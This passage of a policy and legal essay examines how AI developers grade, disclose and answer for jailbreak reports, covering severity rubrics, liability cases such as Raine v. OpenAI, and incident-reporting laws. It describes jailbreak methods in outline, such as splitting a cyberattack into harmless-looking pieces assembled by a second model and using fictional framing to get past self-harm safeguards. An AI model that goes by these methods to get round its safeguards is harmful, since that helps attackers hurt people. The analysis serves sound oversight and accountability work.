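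The remaining four did, but only with help from a second, less capable model. In three, that model assembled the attack from harmless-looking material that Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, which targeted Log4Shell, Fable 5.1 wrote some components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them. The other model wrote the part that aimed the attack. Anthropic stressed that these methods took a lot of manual work, applied only to those tasks and depended on the second model for the critical steps.

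This is far more useful to an outsider than a bare statement that nothing critical turned up. A reader can dispute the classification, for example by arguing that a skilled attacker would split a forbidden job into permitted pieces. Anthropic can fairly answer that blocking every piece would mean blocking ordinary programming. But readers can't check the capability gain. Anthropic wrote that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided, but it reported no test of this. The report also omits any severity ratings that Trajectory Labs may have given its own findings.

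### Grading by the government

Shortly before Anthropic published its scale, CNAS proposed that the government assess jailbreaks itself, using four axes similar to Anthropic's. The CNAS scheme covers every kind of misuse, including biology, for which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its bounty rubric.

| What the grader considers | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| Range of requests that the jailbreak unlocks | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, within one field or across several |
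| Danger of what the model provides | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many people can get the method | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Length and independence of the model's work | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is how long a jailbreak keeps working, whether for a single answer, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. This matters in hacking, where an attacker may want the model to run a whole operation.

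Secrecy lowers a jailbreak's diffusion rating on CNAS's scheme too. That scale runs from a single sophisticated team, through groups that share methods, to a technique and finally a complete prompt that anyone can read online. But CNAS doesn't add its four ratings together, so a low rating for diffusion can't cancel out a high one for danger. The drawback is that two officials could agree on all four ratings and still choose very different responses.

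Under the plan, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run a permanent process for new jailbreaks. They would reproduce each attack and variations on it, try it on other developers' models, rate its severity and share the results across the government. The response would depend on the risk, and could range from a patch for a mild jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access for a severe one. The agencies would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

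Having government testers reproduce the attack would be the biggest improvement on current practice. They could check for themselves whether weaker models can do the same thing, and try variations of the attack to see whether a fix covers more than one wording. Testing other companies' models would also fill a gap in Anthropic's scale, which doesn't count how many developers' models share a weakness.

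The public might still learn very little. CNAS proposes that the agencies authorize disclosure in a way that minimizes security risk, but it doesn't propose a duty to publish ratings. Officials also have their own interests, especially after acting against a company, as they did in June. Publishing a rating on each axis, along with the results for other models, would at least give independent experts something specific to dispute.

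### Published rubrics and independent appeal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a submission counts as highly severe. 0DIN, which runs a bounty program for AI flaws, already does something close to this by describing its tests and pass marks in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. Its anthrax test, for example, checks for signs that an answer contains material on making a weapon, and a score of at least 70% qualifies for submission. Researchers with an account can run the tests on their own results before submitting them.

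0DIN also rates each technique from 0 to 10 according to how many models and companies it affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the output is. A finder can therefore predict the rating and challenge a surprising one. A test that looks for particular signs may still pass an answer that contains all the right terms but wouldn't work, so someone with expertise has to read the dangerous answers.

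A published rubric mainly helps the finder. If an NDA covers the finding, only the finder and the developer know enough about it to apply the rubric, and the finder can't publicly object if the developer misapplies it. Customers would benefit only if the developer also published its grades or the NDA let finders describe their results in general terms.

Resilient Cyber also questions who writes the scale. It compares Anthropic and its partners to software companies running their own system for scoring flaws, and would prefer to move the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software risks. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws, and the writer has a stake in the recommendation as a founding member of that project. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, so the move would reduce the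 developers' control but not end it.

Even a neutral scale can mislead people who rely on it too heavily. Resilient Cyber reports that US federal agencies long used CVSS severity scores to set repair deadlines, although research had found that using those scores alone to choose which flaws to fix was no better than choosing at random. The government has since replaced those deadlines with a method that considers more of the circumstances. Scoring jailbreaks has the same problem, because one technique may do little harm in a customer service chatbot but a great deal in an agent that controls a company's servers.

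Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, a finder who disagreed with the developer's grade could appeal to an independent expert, who would assess the submission against the published rubric. The developer could still override the expert, but its leadership would have to approve the decision, and it would have to include its overrides in published totals. A company that habitually graded too low would then damage its reputation. Eventually, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an outside organization to grade reports for every developer against one rubric and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

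The proposal doesn't say who would choose the expert. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic picked its own, and officials dismissed her. Choosing from a list of experts that developers and testers had agreed on in advance would avoid that. An appeal also starts only when a finder objects, and a finder satisfied with the reward would have little reason to object to a grade that was too low. Published totals show a pattern only if there are enough appeals. If a developer reported a single override in a year, readers couldn't tell whether it had corrected an expert's mistake or hidden the year's most serious jailbreak, unless the expert was also free to publish the grade and the reasons for it.

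## Proving in court what a developer knew

If someone is hurt and sues, a court can order the developer to hand over jailbreak reports, severity grades and internal messages that no customer or journalist could get. But the injured person has to start the lawsuit without those documents, and the public may never see them even if the lawsuit succeeds.

Suppose a tester in a bounty program finds a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make several toxins, and reports it in March under an NDA. In April the developer rates it low severity and puts off a fix. In June the developer tells the public that its safeguards reliably block help with poisons. In July a man uses nearly the same jailbreak to get a recipe and poisons a coworker, who survives and wants to sue the developer.

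### What the injured person must prove

To win a negligence claim, the coworker would have to show that the developer owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused a real injury. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law that judges often follow, measures reasonable care by the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm and the burden of preventing it. Under the same rules, a company can be negligent because its conduct foreseeably lets someone else do wrong.

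A legal duty is difficult to establish when the person who caused the harm is a criminal. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that people generally have no duty to protect someone from another person's crime unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, or helped create the danger. The coworker would argue that the developer helped create the danger because its model supplied the recipe, and the developer would answer that it merely failed to stop a determined poisoner.

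Product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. California has two tests for a defective design, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A product fails one test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. It fails the other if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under this second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the risks don't outweigh the benefits. Juries applying it consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. In many other states, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

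A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. Knowledge matters here even though the liability is called strict. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the same court limited the duty to warn to risks that the manufacturer knew of or could have known from the best scientific knowledge of the time. This theory helps a parent who, if warned, would have kept a child off a chatbot more than it helps the coworker, since a warning to users would hardly have deterred the poisoner.

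US courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product under liability law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a companion chatbot, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims could proceed to the extent they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Courts also usually limit these claims to personal injury and property damage, so a business that lost only money to a hacker using a jailbroken model would have difficulty bringing one.

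### What the earlier report adds

The confidential documents would help the coworker with some parts of the case much more than others.

| Event | How the coworker would use it | The developer's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Report in March | The developer knew of the weakness four months before the poisoning | The poisoner used a different trick |
| Low grade in April | It played down an obvious danger | The grade was a reasonable judgment at the time |
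| Safety claim in June | It reassured the public while it knew of a gap | The claim was about the safeguards as a whole, and the coworker never relied on it |
| Poisoning in July | A fix in the spring would have prevented it | The man could have found the recipe elsewhere, or another way past the safeguards |

Even without the March report, the coworker could show that jailbreaks in general are foreseeable, since developers publicly offer rewards for finding them. The report is valuable because it identifies a specific weakness and type of harm, and gives a date from which a jury can measure the delay.

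It may also lead to evidence of a safer design. If an engineer had written in April that a new classifier would block the trick, the developer could hardly argue that no fix was possible. But a fix can also block harmless requests, as Anthropic's did after the Amazon finding. A jury weighing risks against benefits would have to consider those blocked requests, and a developer could reasonably defend accepting some risk.

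The reported jailbreak needn't be identical to the one the poisoner used for the report to count as notice. Under *Laird v. T. W. Mather* (1958), a California case about a fall on a staircase, an earlier accident can prove notice if it should have drawn the defendant's attention to the danger. Courts want closer similarity when a claimant uses past events to prove the defect itself. So a report about a quite different jailbreak might show that the developer knew its biology safeguards were weak, without showing that fixing that jailbreak would have stopped the poisoner.

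Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. If an ordinary search would have produced the same recipe, the jailbreak made little difference, however badly the developer treated the tester. The coworker would need an expert to compare what the jailbreak provided with what a search would have, which is close to how Anthropic's severity scale assesses capability gain.

A developer's knowledge can also increase the damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank had failed in Ford's own crash tests. The tests mattered because they showed that managers had known about the danger and sold the car anyway. A jailbreak report with a dismissive reply could be similar evidence against an AI developer.

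### Before the lawsuit and on filing

Before suing, the coworker could collect the June safety claim, the developer's published test results and whatever the police found on the poisoner's phone. The tester has the most useful information but would risk a lawsuit by volunteering it, and may not know that the poisoning was connected to the March report.

US courts offer little help at this stage. California's Code of Civil Procedure lets people preserve evidence before a lawsuit, but expressly bars them from using that procedure to find out whether they have a claim. The federal rule is similarly narrow. Texas's Rule 202 is broader and allows a deposition to investigate a possible claim. Elsewhere, a lawyer who is paid only if the case succeeds must decide whether to spend heavily on it without knowing that the March report exists.

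Californians generally have two years to sue over an injury, and an NDA with no end date will outlast that deadline. In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), the state's Supreme Court held that the filing period for a product claim starts only when the injured person has reason to suspect the product. That would give more time to someone who had no idea a chatbot was involved, but little to the coworker if the police found the conversation within a week.

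The complaint must then survive an early motion to dismiss. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), federal courts have required enough facts to make a claim plausible. The coworker can't allege the date of a report that nobody has mentioned. Federal Rule 11 lets a claimant plead facts that further investigation will probably support, if the complaint identifies them as such. But a bare guess that the developer "must have known" may fail.

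Secrecy does the most harm here, because if a judge dismisses the case, the developer may never have to produce documents. The harm depends on the claim. A design claim doesn't depend on what the developer knew, so the coworker could plead one using the poisoner's conversation and public evidence of similar jailbreaks. Someone seeking punitive damages needs much more evidence of the developer's state of mind.

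### Discovery, sealing and settlement

In discovery, each side can demand evidence from the other. Federal Rule 26 covers anything relevant and not privileged, within limits of cost and proportion. The coworker could ask for every report since January that described a way to get the AI's help with toxins, along with the grades, replies and record of any fix. Under Rule 45, the coworker could also subpoena the tester or a bounty platform such as HackerOne.

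An NDA generally can't stop a court from compelling evidence. In *Grumman Aerospace v. Titanium Metals* (1981), a federal court in New York enforced a subpoena for a report covered by a private confidentiality agreement. It reasoned that companies can't agree to withhold relevant evidence from someone else's lawsuit. The tester could therefore testify under a court order, even though calling the coworker's lawyer a month earlier might have breached the NDA.

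A developer could try to keep jailbreak reports from being disclosed in a lawsuit by sending them through its lawyers. *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) protects what employees tell company lawyers to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Hiring an expert through lawyers doesn't always keep the expert's report confidential either. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons.

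The speed of discovery varies widely. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) for a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe includes claims of negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She alleged that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that she sued the day after OpenAI suspended the man's account on April 8, and that the judge gave the company until April 17 to provide his chat logs. The case was an emergency, and the request covered one person's conversations. A search of a company's jailbreak reports would cover far more material and give the company more to object to.

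The coworker's lawyers would probably read the March report under a protective order, which limits who can see evidence and what they can do with it. Courts grant these orders for good cause, including to protect trade secrets. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the US Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from publishing what it had learned as a party to a lawsuit. The lawyers might therefore know when the developer learned of the jailbreak but be unable to tell a reporter or a second victim.

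Evidence is harder to keep secret once a party relies on it in court. Under *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), federal courts in the western states need compelling reasons to seal documents attached to a motion that could decide the case. California's Rule 2.550 requires an overriding interest and a seal no wider than necessary, although it exempts material filed only for discovery disputes. Under these rules, a judge could easily justify sealing a working prompt or a toxin recipe, but would find it much harder to justify sealing the date of the report or the April grade, especially after the jailbreak has been fixed.

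Most of this material never reaches a trial, because civil cases usually settle. A settlement can require both sides to keep quiet and the claimant's lawyers to return or destroy the documents, which leaves the next victim with only the public record. AI Productivity, a technology site, reported that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, and noted that a settlement sets no precedent. A few states limit such secrecy. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act makes agreements unenforceable if they conceal a public hazard, including a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again.

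### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defense

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a private jailbreak report made a developer liable. The closest important case involves a user who allegedly got around ChatGPT's safeguards himself. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods.

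To argue that a safer design was possible, the family alleges that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, also describes their argument that ChatGPT was not as safe as an ordinary customer would expect.

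OpenAI answered that November, blaming the harm at least partly on his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Futurism reported that the company also accused him of breaking its terms of service. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers said the model had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

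The defense is strongest on causation and shared fault. If a model offered help a hundred times, that counts in the developer's favor, and California juries can reduce damages for a user's own conduct even in a strict liability case. The defense is weaker on foreseeability. California's standard jury instructions require the misuse to be "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", and pretending that a request is for a story is one of the oldest and best-known jailbreaks. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had given the teenager the idea by telling him it could discuss suicide for "writing or world-building".

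A private report would strengthen that reply. If testers had told OpenAI that fictional framing defeated its self-harm safeguards, the company would struggle to call the same move unforeseeable. Hundreds of successful attempts in its own logs could also prove that the move was foreseeable. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see how customers use it, which makers of power tools seldom can. To prove the product defective, the family would also have to show that a reasonable design would have prevented the death.

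The terms of service are a weak defense against claims by people who never agreed to them. The poisoned coworker in the example did not misuse anything, so the developer could blame only the poisoner. Criminal conduct can break the chain of causation, but less readily if the safeguards were supposed to prevent that kind of crime.

The case also shows that sealing can change during a lawsuit. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the family had quoted the chats selectively, and that the company had filed the transcripts under seal because they were sensitive. By December 17, the family had chosen to keep only selected parts sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision. The secrecy protected a dead teenager's privacy as well as the company, and his family was better placed than OpenAI to judge how much of that privacy to give up.

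Progress has been slow. On February 3, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped Raine with eleven other suits against OpenAI, over the Raine family's opposition. Until a trial judge was assigned, it paused all twelve suits and barred new discovery motions, though the parties still had to try to settle existing disagreements over evidence. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the claims as traditional product liability applied to a new technology.

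By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift thought the litigation could last for years. In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, which it expected to join the others. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. These cases appear to have produced no ruling on the misuse defense so far.

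### What a developer knew about a user

Other suits depend on whether OpenAI knew what a particular person was planning. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October the widow was also opposing a free-speech defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

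A jailbreak report would not answer OpenAI's argument about the gunman, because it reveals a weakness in the model but not who will exploit it. It would help a claimant who argued that the company should have made the model safer for everyone. Families filed seven suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in federal court in San Francisco in April. They allege that OpenAI knew about the shooter in particular, and that it was negligent because it didn't tell the authorities about the shooter after the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026).

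A second lawsuit over the same events can provide another way to obtain evidence. OpenAI tried to halt a federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, because a California court was already hearing a related one. Both concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that the judge refused on April 13, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

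State governments have an advantage over private claimants because consumer laws commonly let an attorney general demand documents before suing. On October 14, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main allegation as unfounded claims of safety and reports that the states point out that some guardrails are easy to get around. In a case like that, the June statement in the example would be central, and the March report could show that the developer had reason to doubt the statement when making it.

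### The European Union's approach

Most EU countries have nothing like American discovery, so the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, could make a bigger difference there. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but it covers only products put on the market after December 9, 2026, so it would not apply to a poisoning in July of that year.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut this. US judges can also punish a party that withholds evidence, but they have more discretion over the penalty.

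European claimants therefore face a similar problem at the start, since they need a plausible case before they can see the developer's files. But they may need those files less, because the directive doesn't require proof of fault, and under Article 13 a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The coworker would still have to prove that the model was defective, although Article 10 can also ease that burden when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A companion proposal would have given similar access to evidence in negligence claims over AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

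### Whether liability discourages records

Developers have a reason to avoid having a dated report if it could help a plaintiff win a lawsuit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave trace this argument to legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of liability could deter developers from documenting risks, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." They suggest this fear may help explain why some companies don't answer jailbreak reports, including one Barton-Cooper sent to SpaceXAI.

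Developers do have this incentive, but there is little evidence that it drives their behavior. An overworked safety team would produce the same silence, and Anthropic and OpenAI pay people to create the kind of records that the incentive would lead them to avoid. Silence is also a poor legal strategy. For example, Barton-Cooper's email could help a claimant show that SpaceXAI had been warned.

Negligence law also covers what a company should have known, so deliberate ignorance is not a complete defense. In a 2024 report for the research organization RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey warned that developers could substantially increase their exposure to liability by neglecting leading safety practices such as rigorous testing. A developer without records would struggle to prove that it had been careful. If it deleted reports after it could anticipate a lawsuit, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure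 37 would let the court punish it, though the harshest penalties apply only to deliberate destruction.

Liability probably affects what people write more than whether they test. An engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read a message may phone instead, or rate a jailbreak's severity as "low" when "high, but we can't fix it this month" would be more honest. The resulting records would mislead a court and be less useful to the engineers who decide what to fix.

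### The dispute over SB 3444

In Illinois, the debate over liability turned to SB 3444, a bill to shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the shield covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It would have applied even if a model had helped someone make a biological weapon.

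OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson said in April that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Law professor Anat Lior told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't require fault, let alone intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

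In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield in SB 3444. Miller (2026) reports in *It's just a bill* that she said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the shield for an endorsement. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported another bill, SB 315, that would require outside audits. SB 3444 was still in committee in late March, according to the legislature's record, and the experts Munis interviewed thought it was unlikely to pass.

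A shield like this could make the problem of records worse for jailbreaks, even though it would give developers less reason to fear writing things down. A claimant would have to prove recklessness, which usually means that the developer knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. A private report would then be about the only evidence that could defeat the shield, and a developer that had never accepted one would be much safer from liability than under ordinary negligence law.

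### Protecting honest records

A narrower reform would protect some of what developers write without protecting them from liability. US law already does this in places. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops claimants from citing repairs made after an injury as proof of negligence or a defect, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. If the coworker sued in federal court, the rule would generally cover a new classifier added in August, after the poisoning, but not a fix made in May, before it. California's rule is narrower, since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) allows such evidence in strict liability cases.

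Courts have been reluctant to go further. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a shipping company wanted to keep the minutes of its safety committee from an injured worker, arguing that disclosure would discourage frank reviews. A federal appeals court rejected the argument because it thought companies would continue routine safety reviews anyway, since they have good reasons to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow.

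Hospitals have more protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Analysis that a hospital prepares for an approved safety organization is largely privileged, but the patient's original medical records are not. A similar law for jailbreaks could protect an engineer's candid discussion of why a safeguard failed, provided the developer shared it with an independent body. Claimants could still obtain the tester's report, its arrival date, the grade and the date of any fix, as they can with medical records.

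The boundary would be hard to draw, because the April grade is both a fact about what the developer did and a product of its internal analysis. A developer might also move embarrassing material into the protected category, as companies already try to do with legal privilege. Protection could depend on the developer acknowledging each report within a fixed time and preserving the basic record, so a company that ignored its testers would not be protected.

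## Confidential reports to regulators and government testers

Defenders of secrecy can accept that someone should check how developers handle jailbreaks but argue that regulators can do it instead of the public. An official can read a working jailbreak without posting it online and, unlike a customer, may be able to fine the developer or take its model off the market. That could work, but only if regulators hear about jailbreaks.

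California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law will do the same from January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has its own reporting duty, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet it. The table shows how these rules apply to two cases. In the first, a tester reports a universal jailbreak for biology in March, the developer fixes it in September, and no misuse comes to light. In the second, someone uses the same jailbreak to poison one person.

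| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Jailbreak with no known harm | No report | No report | No report | No incident report, but perhaps an updated safety report |
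| Jailbreak used to poison one person | No report | No report | No report | Report within 15 days, or 10 if the victim dies |
| Public access | Incident reports exempt | Incident reports exempt | Incident reports exempt; redacted audits published | Summaries of safety reports, where necessary |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

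### Why a harmless jailbreak is not an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
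- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

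The March jailbreak fits none of these. Nobody touched the weights or suffered harm, and although a user tricked the model, the model did not deceive its developer. On a natural reading, the poisoning doesn't count either, because it injured only one person. If the same method had killed 60 people, the developer would have to report it, unless much the same recipe was already public.

New York and Illinois use almost exactly the same definition. Their 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, and all three states require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. But none of these deadlines applies to a jailbreak that doesn't count as an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because developers will operate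 in all three states. If so, the national standard effectively omits jailbreaks that cause no harm.

New York nearly adopted a broader rule. Willkie (2025) describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that also covered incidents giving "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. A universal biology jailbreak that went unfixed for six months could well have met that test. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, aligned key definitions with California's.

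Leaving most jailbreaks out of reports to regulators is defensible, because testers can make 100,000 attempts in a single bounty and a regulator who received every rude or trivial answer would have trouble finding the dangerous ones. A severity threshold would deal with this better than waiting until a jailbreak causes casualties, although the developer would probably grade the severity. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could therefore try to require reports of severe jailbreaks without a new law, though a developer might challenge such a rule as exceeding what legislators intended.

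### False statements and the Illinois audits

The state laws apply to jailbreaks indirectly, through what developers say. All three prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the developer announced in June that its safeguards reliably blocked help with biological weapons, and the March jailbreak was still unfixed, an attorney general might have a case. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that promised in its framework to fix severe jailbreaks within a month could face a penalty for taking six.

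Someone would first have to tell the attorney general about the jailbreak. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it doesn't give the office power to demand a company's jailbreak records. The attorney general has general investigative powers but would need a reason to use them. The fines are also small for the companies involved. SB 53 counts a developer as large only if it makes more than $500 million a year in revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

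Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, could uncover more. The state is the first to require annual independent audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

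An audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not how well its safeguards work. Still, an auditor can hardly judge whether the June announcement was misleading without asking what the company knew about jailbreaks. The auditor could then obtain the March report, but would have to think to ask for it.

The auditor then reports to the developer, which publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives the redacted copy. If officials ask to see the report, the law gives them access "with redactions", which can protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Those grounds justify withholding a working prompt from the public, but they seem a weaker reason to limit the attorney general, who has to enforce the law, to what the developer publishes.

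The states also disclose little of what they receive. Incident reports are exempt from their public records laws, and each state will publish only an annual summary with anonymized totals. Officials must leave out anything that would compromise security or trade secrets. The first summaries are due in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The totals can show that incidents are becoming more common, but not which developer had them or whether officials responded well.

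### What the European AI Office receives

The EU's rules cover more kinds of harm. The European AI Office's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly.

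These rules would probably cover the theft of data from about 200 companies that Anthropic linked to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters. In California, the same theft would count only if the model had worked without meaningful human oversight and the damage had exceeded $1 billion. In Europe, a developer's report must also eventually explain the root cause of an incident, including the inputs used and how anyone got around the safeguards, so the AI Office would learn how the jailbreak worked as well as what harm it did.

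The March jailbreak hurt nobody, so it wouldn't require an incident report, but the AI Office might learn of it through a "Model Report". Developers that sign the code give the office these reports to explain why each model's risks are acceptable. They must update a report if they have reason to think its explanation no longer holds, for example after a "near miss", a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. A universal biology jailbreak that stayed open for six months would seem to qualify, but a narrow one that revealed textbook chemistry would not.

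The developer makes that judgment first, and only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". But the code also requires a new report on a company's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each report must describe the safeguards and their limitations, so the developer would find it hard to leave out a serious jailbreak for long.

The AI Office also gets better evidence than the states. Developers send it unredacted Model Reports unless national security law requires redactions. The reports include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more, so its staff don't have to rely on the company's interpretation. But developers attach outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. An NDA could therefore keep a tester's own report from the office,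 though the developer would still have to describe the results.

Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the code is voluntary and leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act but can show compliance in other ways. To enforce the Act, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls since August 2, 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can also impose the fines in the table under Article 101.

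act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission doesn't treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure developers who worry about creating evidence against themselves, but it doesn't stop an injured person from trying to use the report in court.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its US counterpart, look for jailbreaks themselves, so they don't have to wait for a developer to report one, but they depend on the developer for access. When the British government founded its institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to major new models before and after release, and neither company was legally required to sign.

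Cooperation can give government testers far more access and information than a bounty participant gets. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had let both institutes test several versions of its safeguards, including some with protections removed, and had explained how the safeguards worked. The testers found a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign part of its defenses instead of just blocking one prompt.

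Direct tests are valuable because safeguards are hard to judge from other measurements. Davies found that scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Models that people could download were 15 times easier to jailbreak than those that developers kept on their own servers.

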